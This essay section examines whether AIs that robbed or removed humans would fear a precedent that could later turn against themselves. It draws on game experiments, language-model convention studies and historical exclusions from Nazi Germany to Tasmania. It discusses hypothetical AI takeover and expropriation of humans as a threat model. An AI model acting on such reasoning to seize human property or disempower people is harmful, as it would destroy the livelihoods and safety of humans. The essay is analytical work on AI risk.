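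People can also support their predecessors for reasons unrelated to being watched. In *Transfers and reciprocity in overlapping generations experiments* (1995), players made fairly large voluntary transfers to other generations, but the amounts hardly depended on whether later players could monitor and reward them. There were only weak signs of reciprocity between generations. An AI that behaved like this might spare humans for reasons other than fear of its successor's judgement.

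### Mistreatment and the people who suffer it

People who are treated badly may treat others badly. In a 2014 study, Kurt Gray, Adrian Ward and Michael Norton told people how a stranger had divided some money with them, then let them divide a new sum with someone who had played no part in the first division. People passed on greed more than generosity.

This kind of spreading would not protect humans, because it would start with them. When AIs rob humans, the humans have the grievance, and by then they may have nobody weaker to take it out on. The AIs have only gained, so they have no grievance to pass on. Once a strong AI had robbed a weak one, passed-on greed might speed up an unravelling, since the victim might recover its losses from an even weaker AI, but it gives no reason to expect that first theft among AIs.

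### Conventions among language models

Language models can form conventions without anyone directing them. In a 2025 experiment, Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli repeatedly paired models from a larger population and rewarded them for picking the same name. The population converged on one name, although each model could learn only from its own encounters. Adding a minority of models that always used a different name could overturn the convention.

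Models can evidently follow a rule because others follow it, as both sides in the dispute assume AIs would. The effect of committed minorities suggests that a group of AIs that always defended humans might pull others towards a broad norm, and that a group that always robbed humans might do the opposite. But a model loses nothing by switching to a new name once its partners have switched, whereas an AI that defends humans against a majority could lose a great deal of trade. The experiment also covered only one convention in one setting, so it did not test whether changing one rule would affect another.

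### Higher stakes and a closer test

Most of these players were competing for small sums, but that may matter less than it seems. *Social Learning and Coordination in High-Stakes Games* (2003) analyses the television show *Friend or Foe*, whose contestants decide whether to share their winnings or try to take everything. Almost half chose to share, and the proportion did not change as the prize rose from $200 to more than $10,000. Their choices did change markedly when they could watch earlier episodes. Precedents set by strangers can therefore influence people when large sums are at stake, though no contestant risked losing everything they owned.

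A more serious limitation is that the players were so similar. Nearly all were students of about equal ability, and they could not attack one another, destroy anything valuable or vote anyone out. An experiment closer to the dispute would give some players red badges and others blue ones, make the red players weak, and let a majority confiscate the red players' money and remove them. The blue players would differ in strength and could destroy their own money if others tried to take it. Once the red players were gone, the experimenter would record how often the remaining players tried to take the weakest blue player's money or remove that player.

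The most important comparison would be with groups in which the red players left because of a computer fault and their money was divided among the rest. The remaining players would have the same wealth and power as in the groups that had voted, but nobody would have expelled anyone. If the weakest blue players fared equally badly in both sets of groups, the balance of power would explain it. If they fared worse after a vote, the precedent would have carried over despite the different badges. Researchers could run the same test with language models in the blue seats and people in the red ones, replacing the badges with the distinction actually in dispute, between AIs and humans.

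## What past exclusions show

Researchers cannot take everything a group of people owns to see how others react, but governments have done so many times, and both camps cite the results. Assadi points to Nazi Germany and revolutionary Russia, where persecution reached people who had thought themselves safe. Yudkowsky and Soares point to animals and conquered peoples, whose losses did little harm to those who caused them. No historical case matches the computer fault, in which the victims disappear without anybody expelling them. The next best evidence is how rulers chose their later victims and what people at the time feared would happen next.

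### Niemöller

Guive Assadi imagines that AIs tempted to rob humans would think "first they came for the humans", echoing a confession by the German pastor Martin Niemöller. In Assadi's account, Niemöller supported Hitler and did not object to discrimination against Jews until the regime turned on Christians of Jewish descent, some of them in his own congregation. He then concluded that people protect themselves by not violating the rights of others.

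The first half of this is roughly right. According to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Martin Niemöller*, Niemöller voted for the Nazis in March 1933 and soon led the opposition to a church faction that wanted to ban pastors with Jewish ancestry. But he was also defending the church's independence, and his attitude hardened after a meeting with Hitler in January 1934 revealed that the secret police had tapped his phone. They arrested him in 1937, and he remained a prisoner until 1945.

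The historian Harold Marcuse traces Niemöller's lesson to November 1945, when Niemöller went back to Dachau, the concentration camp where he had been a prisoner, and saw a sign with the dates 1933 to 1945. He had been free for the first four of those years, while the regime was locking up Communists, and he had done nothing for them. In a speech the next year, he was confessing guilt more than recommending prudence, and he listed the Communists first, then the incurably ill, and only then the church.

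Niemöller's life is good evidence that a bystander can be wrong about where persecution will stop, but not that the fear of being next restrains anyone, because he drew the lesson twelve years too late. AIs might do better, since they would know his story. But even with foresight, Niemöller might not have acted, because a pastor who knew what was coming would still have had an excellent reason not to speak up first. In the same speech, he wondered what would have happened if all 14,000 Protestant pastors had spoken up in 1933 or 1934, and guessed that the regime would have beheaded 30,000 to 40,000 Protestants.

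### How the killing of patients spread

The Nazis' first programme of mass murder targeted disabled people. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Nazi "Euthanasia" Program* describes how it expanded. In August 1939 the interior ministry ordered doctors and midwives to report disabled children under three. Medical staff at first killed only infants and toddlers, but later also killed youths up to 17. By autumn 1939 the planners were sending hospitals and homes for the aged questionnaires about adult patients that emphasised their ability to work. By the end of the war the victims included old people, people hurt in bombing raids and foreign forced labourers. Historians estimate that the programme killed about 250,000 people.

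The category could expand because it depended partly on usefulness, which people lose gradually and for many reasons. In Germany, it grew to include several new groups within six years. Assadi warned that AIs would endanger themselves by adopting a similar test.

The programme also prepared the way for the murder of the Jews, mainly by supplying methods and staff rather than by setting a precedent. The Nazi Party had demanded in 1920 that Jews lose their citizenship, long before it killed any patients. The planners of the genocide copied the programme's gas chambers, and people who had proved reliable in killing patients went on to work at Belzec, Sobibor and Treblinka. Many historians add that rival officials tried to outdo one another, so that each measure made a harsher one easier to propose.

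On these accounts, the early killings changed what the killers were able and willing to do. Assadi's argument, by contrast, is about what possible victims come to expect. AIs that seized human property would need ways to rewrite ownership records, freeze accounts and get past guards. Those tools would work against AI owners too, even if every AI agreed that only humans were acceptable targets. A sharp line between humans and AIs might reduce the fear of a second seizure without making one harder to carry out.

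German ancestry did not guarantee safety either. According to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Nazi Propaganda*, the regime counted as members of the national community only people it considered genetically and socially valuable. It called others "community aliens" even if they had "German blood". Membership therefore depended on perceived social value as well as ancestry, and officials had wide discretion over who qualified. A norm that protected "AIs that contribute" would have the same weakness.

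Exclusion can also worsen in stages for a single group. *The Development of Holocaust Research* recounts that the historian Raul Hilberg divided the destruction of the European Jews into definition, expropriation, concentration and annihilation. Officials first had to decide who counted as a Jew, and they took Jews' property before killing them. That sequence gives humans little reason to expect that they would lose only their property.

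### A bishop's warning

On 3 August 1941, while it could still make a difference, Clemens August von Galen, the Catholic bishop of Münster, appealed to the fear of being next in a sermon against the killing of patients. He warned that if the state could kill "unproductive" people, then "woe betide us all when we become old and frail", as translated in the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *German Bishop Condemns The Killing Of People With Disabilities*. His warning is Assadi's argument from obsolescence applied to human beings.

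The law had already failed to protect the patients. Galen (1941), in *Excerpt from Bishop von Galen's Sermon*, reminded the congregation that murder still carried the death penalty. He said he had reported a planned removal of patients to the prosecutor and the police, but neither had told him of any action. The sermon nonetheless worried the regime. A propaganda official reported that Galen had told mothers the state would murder their sons if they came home wounded, and feared that families with men at the front would believe it. Another official wanted to hang the bishop, but Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, objected that this would lose the regime the support of Münster, and perhaps of all Westphalia, for the rest of the war.

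Hitler ordered a halt on 24 August. The warning had worked when Galen's listeners could easily imagine becoming old or disabled and the regime needed their cooperation. AIs may or may not meet these two conditions.

The success was also limited. Staff kept killing children after the halt, and a year later resumed killing adults, more discreetly and at many more institutions. The six gassing centres killed 70,273 people before the halt, so roughly 180,000 of the estimated victims died in other ways or later. Potential victims can stop an open policy without noticing that a secret one has replaced it.

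Galen's own concern was limited. Six weeks after the sermon, he wrote a letter endorsing the war against "Judeo-Bolshevism". When the regime began deporting Jews from Germany that autumn, it met no protest on a similar scale. Fear of precedent seems to have protected people in a condition that anyone might enter, such as frailty, but to have done almost nothing for people in a group that others did not expect to join, such as Jews.

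### Russian landowners, peasants and party members

Revolutionary Russia is the clearest case of people profiting from one expropriation and losing everything in another. In November 1917 the Bolsheviks abolished the landlords' ownership of land without compensation, and peasants divided up the estates. From late 1929 the state forced the peasants into collective farms. It deported about 1.8 million of them in 1930 and 1931 as "kulaks", supposedly rich peasants, and several million people died in the famine that followed. The state also killed many of the party's own leaders. Nikita Khrushchev told a closed session in 1956 that the authorities had arrested and shot 98 of the 139 members and candidates of the Central Committee elected in 1934.

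Ideology, rather than precedent, explains most of the early exclusions. Even before they took power, the Bolsheviks wanted to end private farming. They tolerated the peasants' seizure of land because they needed peasant support, and would probably have turned on small farmers even if the landlords had fled abroad and left their estates empty. Officials were looser in choosing particular victims. They could call a poor peasant a "sub-kulak" for resisting, so owning little property did not guarantee safety. The secret police were founded in 1917 to fight the revolution's enemies and were later used to kill revolutionaries.

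Property rights also came back for a while. In 1921 Lenin's New Economic Policy replaced the seizure of grain with a tax and allowed private trade, and peasants worked their own plots for most of the decade. Expropriation therefore does not always destroy trust permanently, but the peasants' later fate suggests that they would have been wise not to trust the return of their property rights.

Assadi draws mainly an economic lesson from this period. In the AXRP interview, Assadi says that under War Communism, the Bolsheviks' policy from 1918 to 1921, industrial output fell by 80 per cent, urban wages by about two-thirds and the grain harvest by 40 per cent. Moscow and Petrograd lost almost 60 per cent of their people. The Bolsheviks had not expected this. Trotsky later recalled Lenin predicting that their state would be the greatest in the world within half a year.

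If a seizure of human property cut total wealth by 80 per cent, AIs would gain from it only if humans had owned more than 80 per cent to begin with. But in Russia, civil war was wrecking the economy while property was being seized. *Great War, Civil War, and Recovery* (Markevich and Harrison 2011) finds that the economy did somewhat better in the First World War than economists had thought, did correspondingly worse in the Civil War, and did not fully recover under the New Economic Policy. VoxEU's *Russia's national income* puts premature deaths from conflict and famine at 13 million, a tenth of the population. Nobody can say how much of the collapse came from confiscation and how much from the fighting, and the two were connected because people fought partly over who would own the land.

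The Bolsheviks were also trying to abolish markets, whereas AIs that robbed only humans would want to keep them. The peasants who seized the estates themselves and kept farming might be a better comparison.

Soviet collectivisation gives some reason to doubt that weak AIs could deter a seizure by threatening to wreck their computers. Many peasants slaughtered their animals rather than hand them over, and the country's cattle herd roughly halved between 1928 and 1933. The state continued collectivising despite losing much of the livestock it had meant to take.

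### Native American land and settlers' titles

In North America, settlers and their governments took most of a continent from its owners while keeping property fairly secure among themselves. Two opinions by Chief Justice John Marshall of the US Supreme Court illustrate how.

Georgia sold a vast tract of land through a corrupt deal and then cancelled the sale. In *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810), Chief Justice Marshall ruled that the state could not take the land back from a later buyer who had done nothing wrong. Native nations still lived on much of the tract. In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), one side claimed land through investors who had bought it from Native sellers in the 1770s, and the other through the federal government. Marshall upheld the federal title. He held that Native people had a right to occupy their land but could sell it only to the government.

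Marshall admitted that it might seem extravagant to treat the discovery of an inhabited country as a conquest, but he wrote that a court could not question the principle "if the property of the great mass of the community originates in it". Settlers' titles rested on the exclusion, so a judge who wanted to keep property secure among settlers had to uphold it. Similarly, if AIs had divided up human wealth, each would hold assets that had once belonged to humans, and reopening the question of human ownership would threaten them all. Assadi expects concern for secure property to protect humans from a seizure, but after a seizure the same concern would lead AIs to uphold it.

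The Cherokees are a harder case for Assadi, because they had done much of what Assadi recommends. They took up American-style farming, adopted a written constitution in 1827 and took their disputes to American courts. In 1832 they effectively won, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Worcester v. Georgia* that Georgia's laws had no force on their land. The state kept giving the land away by lottery. The army drove the Cherokees west in 1838, and perhaps 4,000 of about 16,000 died. Integration into a legal system had not helped them, because the people who ran it would not enforce it on their behalf.

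Assadi blames President Andrew Jackson's racism and the failure to police settlers. Assadi also argues that removal was a mistake even on selfish grounds, because other Native nations could no longer take American promises seriously, which made later negotiations harder and the Indian Wars more costly. This is plausible, but the Seminoles' resistance in Florida is weak evidence for it. They fought removal for seven years and killed or wore out a good part of the small US army, but they were resisting their own expulsion, so their war shows little about the effect of broken promises to others. Native nations also kept signing treaties with the United States, often because they had no better choice, until Congress ended the practice in 1871.

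Even if Assadi is right about the harm to settlers, it arose in their dealings with other members of the excluded group. Settlers still trusted one another's contracts. AIs would face similar harm if they robbed humans country by country and still needed deals with those they had not yet robbed. They could avoid it by robbing all humans at once, or by waiting until they needed nothing from humans.

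Assadi prefers Thomas Jefferson's policy to Jackson's, but it is not reassuring either. Jefferson wanted Native people to switch from hunting to modern farming. They would then need perhaps a tenth of their land, and the United States could obtain the rest through what Assadi calls a semi-coerced sale. Assadi considers this economically rational, though not just. By analogy, rational AIs might leave humans enough to live well on and take the other nine-tenths.

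The taking of land spread widely among Native nations. After the removals, an 1887 law split tribal land into individual plots, and by 1934 Native holdings had shrunk from about 138 million acres to 48 million. Exclusion continued for more than a century, but it kept affecting people who were already excluded.

### Slavery and the colour line

By the 1850s, Americans had held Black people in slavery for some two centuries, and fair-skinned men were not enslaving darker-skinned white ones. The norm had held despite a case for unravelling that is hard to fault, which Abraham Lincoln set out in a private note in about 1854. If A may enslave B because A is white, he argued, then A must be ready to be a slave to the first man he meets with fairer skin. If the reason is that A is cleverer, then anyone cleverer still may enslave A.

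Slaveholders treated race as all-or-nothing. Many people had both African and European ancestors, but the law drew a sharp line anyway. Virginia declared in 1662 that a child would be slave or free according to the condition of the mother, which settled the status of people of mixed descent whom observers might otherwise have classified differently. Human-machine hybrids would blur the boundary of a kind-only norm only as long as AIs lacked a similar rule for sorting them.

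Slaveholders also gave other white people reasons to defend the racial line. In *American Slavery, American Freedom* (1975), the historian Edmund Morgan argued that racial slavery helped rich and poor white Virginians see themselves as equals, after white servants and Black slaves had fought on the same side in a 1676 rebellion. The law placed poor white men in the protected group, which gave them less reason to fear that planters would treat them like slaves next. Strong AIs could similarly reassure weak ones by publicly punishing any theft from an AI.

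Free people whose status was close to that of the enslaved had more to fear. In 1859 Arkansas ordered its free Black residents to leave the state or face enslavement. A few defenders of slavery also accepted the conclusion that Lincoln said followed from their argument. George Fitzhugh of Virginia, for example, wrote in the 1850s that white labourers would be better off with masters too. His ideas alarmed Northerners, some of whom came to oppose slavery partly because they thought its supporters threatened everyone's liberty. The fear of precedent thus had some political effect, mostly among people who lived outside the slave system and gained little from it.

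Slaveholders inside it were more afraid of their victims. After Nat Turner led a revolt in 1831, Virginia's legislature debated whether to end slavery. Assadi recalls on AXRP that one speaker compared slavery to a tiger farm, which may pay the owner but endangers the whole neighbourhood. Each slaveholder took the full profit and bore only part of the risk. The legislature left slavery in place. AIs might similarly fear humans who could revolt, but the danger would end once the AIs had disarmed or killed them.

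### Tasmania and less complete conquests

Assadi concedes that total expropriation was probably rational for the British colonists in one case, Tasmania. The people of Tasmania had been cut off from mainland Australia for around 12,000 years when the colonists arrived in the early 1800s. In Assadi's account, they had lost many technologies in that time and had no authorities the colonists could negotiate with. After years of scattered fighting, the British moved the survivors to a settlement on Flinders Island, where most of them died.

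Assadi thinks the Tasmanian case is a poor guide to AIs because the gap in technology was enormous and the two sides had never shared a system of property. The lack of shared property is the stronger reason, since AIs may eventually open up a technological gap at least as large. There was also some room for negotiation. In the 1830s a colonial agent, George Augustus Robinson, travelled among the remaining bands and persuaded them to stop fighting. The historian Henry Reynolds has argued that the bands believed they were making an agreement and would be able to return home. Today's Aboriginal Tasmanians, who descend partly from women who lived with sealers on nearby islands, reject the idea that their people died out.

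As in America, the colonists' property rights among themselves stayed secure. Australian law did not recognise native title until 1992, about two centuries after colonisation began. The High Court ruling that recognised it left settlers' existing freehold titles intact, so it did not threaten most of those who had inherited the land.

Most conquerors did not take everything. Assadi notes that the Spanish made members of the Aztec royal family into nobles, and that some Indian princes kept their lands throughout British rule. Assadi also retells a medieval chronicle in which the Mongols planned to kill the population of conquered China and turn the country into pasture, until an adviser named Yelü Chucai pointed out that they could tax the people instead.

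These examples count against the idea that the strong always take everything. But in each, the conquerors had a use for the conquered. Local rulers made a country easier to govern, and farmers who were left alive paid taxes. The dispute about AIs concerns humans who neither work nor govern, and it might be simpler to remove them and use their land for something else.

### Animals

The oldest exclusion is that of other animals by humans. On the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares observe that human societies legally protect animals only as far as suits human values and tastes, such as through limited laws for pets and ecosystems. They add that people did not respect the property of dodos or, until fairly recently, even that of humans from other cultures.

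People have always killed and eaten animals without concluding that other people might do the same to them. The norm that protects humans but not animals is therefore the best candidate for a durable norm limited to one kind. But this comparison has the same gap as the one with the hen, because no animals ever owned property under human law and then lost it.

Filan argued on the AXRP podcast that even if animals can't understand an offer of trade, a pig seems to understand not wanting to die, and people kill pigs anyway. If fear of setting a precedent restrained the powerful, humans would spare pigs now so that future AIs would spare humans.

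Assadi first answered that animals do not reciprocate, saying that wild hogs, cattle and horses all kill people and that chickens would too if they were the size of dinosaurs. Filan objected that this changed the argument, which had been that AIs would spare humans out of concern for their own future, whatever humans did in return. Assadi conceded only that humans who kept killing AIs could expect little mercy. That is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why people should be free to kill animals that are harmless to them.

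Assadi's better reply is that most people have never considered that something stronger might one day judge them by how they treat animals, whereas AIs will know from the start that later AIs are coming. This predicts that people who do expect powerful AI will be kinder to animals. Filan guessed that vegetarianism is more common among people who work on AI risk than in the general population, but that most of them still eat meat. Assadi, who used to be vegetarian, said the argument might be a reason to go back to it.

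A survey could test the prediction, but it would have to separate fear of AI from ordinary concern for animals, which may be more common in that group anyway. The people who have thought hardest about being overtaken by AI mostly still eat meat. They may think the chance of influencing an AI is too small to matter, which corresponds to a low *q* in the model of successive AIs.

Persecutors have also exploited the line between humans and animals. Nazi propaganda portrayed Jews as rats, and Hutu extremists in Rwanda called Tutsis cockroaches. The line did not move, but the persecutors talked as if some people were on the animal side of it. An AI that wanted another AI's property could abuse a norm protecting only AIs in the same way if it persuaded others that its rival was really a human tool.

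### Rulers who feared a precedent

Governments sometimes say openly that they follow a rule because they fear what would happen if the rule broke down. In Cairo in July 1964, the Organisation of African Unity pledged to respect the borders its members inherited at independence. Colonial powers had drawn many of these without regard for who lived there, and almost every government could have named a better line. But if one state could redraw its border along ethnic lines, dozens of movements across the continent could claim the same right. The inherited borders were the only ones everybody could identify without an argument. Somalia and Morocco, which both claimed land from their neighbours, did not accept the pledge.

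The borders have changed very little since, but it is less clear whether fear of precedent is the reason. The political scientist Stephen Saideman tested the idea in a 1997 article on the wars of secession in Congo, Nigeria and Yugoslavia. If governments were afraid of setting an example, those most vulnerable to secession at home should have been the least willing to support it abroad. Saideman found that vulnerability did not deter them, and that ethnic ties to either side explained their choices better.

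Julius Nyerere of Tanzania, who had put forward the Cairo resolution, recognised the breakaway state of Biafra in 1968, as did Zambia, Gabon and Ivory Coast. Each country may have reasoned that one more act of support would hardly affect its own borders. AIs that all feared unravelling could reason the same way about joining a seizure that others had started.

Rulers have also had selfish reasons to keep the custom against assassinating foreign leaders. States in Renaissance Italy routinely plotted such murders. By the eighteenth century European governments mostly regarded them as disgraceful, and in 1806 the British foreign secretary, Charles James Fox, warned the French about a man who had offered to kill Napoleon, even though Britain and France were at war. Ward Thomas argues in *Norms and Security* (2000) that moral ideas and the interests of powerful states both shaped this norm. Great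 powers could win wars with armies, but even a weak enemy could use an assassin, and a ruler who sent one invited others to do the same.

Governments have broken the norm against assassination many times. In 1975 a US Senate committee described at least eight plots by the Central Intelligence Agency to kill Fidel Castro, and President Ford banned political assassination the next year. Thomas thought that terrorism and a growing tendency to hold leaders personally responsible for their states' crimes were weakening the norm.

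The most important fact about these two rules for the dispute about AIs is that they protected governments and rulers but not the people they ruled. African governments promised to respect one another's territory, but many of them mistreated the people living on it. European rulers spared one another but sent soldiers to die by the hundred thousand. Both rules were kind-only norms, and neither collapsed because rulers killed people it didn't protect. Rulers did fear setting a precedent, but the precedent they feared was for harming other rulers.

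### Comparing the cases

The table sets the exclusions side by side. The last column gives the people who lost out as each exclusion widened.

| First victims | How clear the line was | Gap in power | Shared legal system | Could the excluders become like the victims? | Later victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German patients | Vague | Very large | Yes | Yes, through age or injury | The old, the bombed and forced labourers |
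| Russian landlords | Vague | Small at first | Yes | Yes, by owning land | Peasants, then party members |
| Native Americans | Clear | Large by 1830 | Partly | No | Other Native nations |
| Black slaves in America | Clear in law | Large | Yes, but as property | No | Free Black people |
| Tasmanians | Clear | Very large | No | No | None among the settlers |
| Animals | Clear | Vast | No | No | More animals |

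Past exclusions spread to people like the excluders when the line between the groups was vague and the excluders could come to resemble the victims, but not when the line was clear and nobody expected to cross it. The gap in power was large in both cases, so it seems to explain little by itself.

We cannot tell from six cases which of the other features mattered, because those features mostly occur together. AIs would probably have a new combination of them. The line between AIs and humans might be as clear as the one between settlers and Native Americans, but AIs would have shared a legal system with their victims and might expect to become obsolete, as Germans expected to grow old. The closest case is the Cherokees, who had adopted much of the settlers' law. Their removal did not backfire on the settlers, but the settlers did not expect to become Cherokees themselves.

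The choice of cases also biases the evidence, because a list of exclusions that people remember as warnings will contain too many that spread. Niemöller's words are famous because the regime did come for him. It never came for millions of other Germans who kept silent, and there is no well-known confession about their silence. The words have also become steadily less reliable as a guide to what happened. *From Warning to Weapon* (Hockenos, 2025) finds no evidence that Niemöller ever spoke them in their familiar form, which emerged in the early 1950s. Since then, Americans have applied them to Muslims, gun owners, the unvaccinated and the radio host Rush Limbaugh.

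The historical record is also biased in the other direction. If the fear of being next stops people from proposing an exclusion, historians have nothing to record. The recorded cases are therefore those in which this fear was too weak to prevent a proposal.

Human feelings also make these precedents harder to apply to AIs. Even when the line between groups was very clear, some people sympathized with those on the other side. White Americans campaigned against slavery, and the Indian Removal Act passed the House of Representatives by only five votes. AIs might feel no such sympathy for humans, in which case a kind-only norm would face less opposition than these exclusions did. Hatred and ideology had the opposite effect, driving Nazis and Bolsheviks to keep choosing new victims even when doing so badly harmed their own interests. Assadi thinks that wars of extermination usually come from such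 motives, whereas the standard worry about AIs concerns unemotional calculation. But Assadi does not rule out that some AIs will develop a nationalism of their own, and Filan suggested that it might be a nationalism of one model, such as Claude, which would divide AIs from one another.
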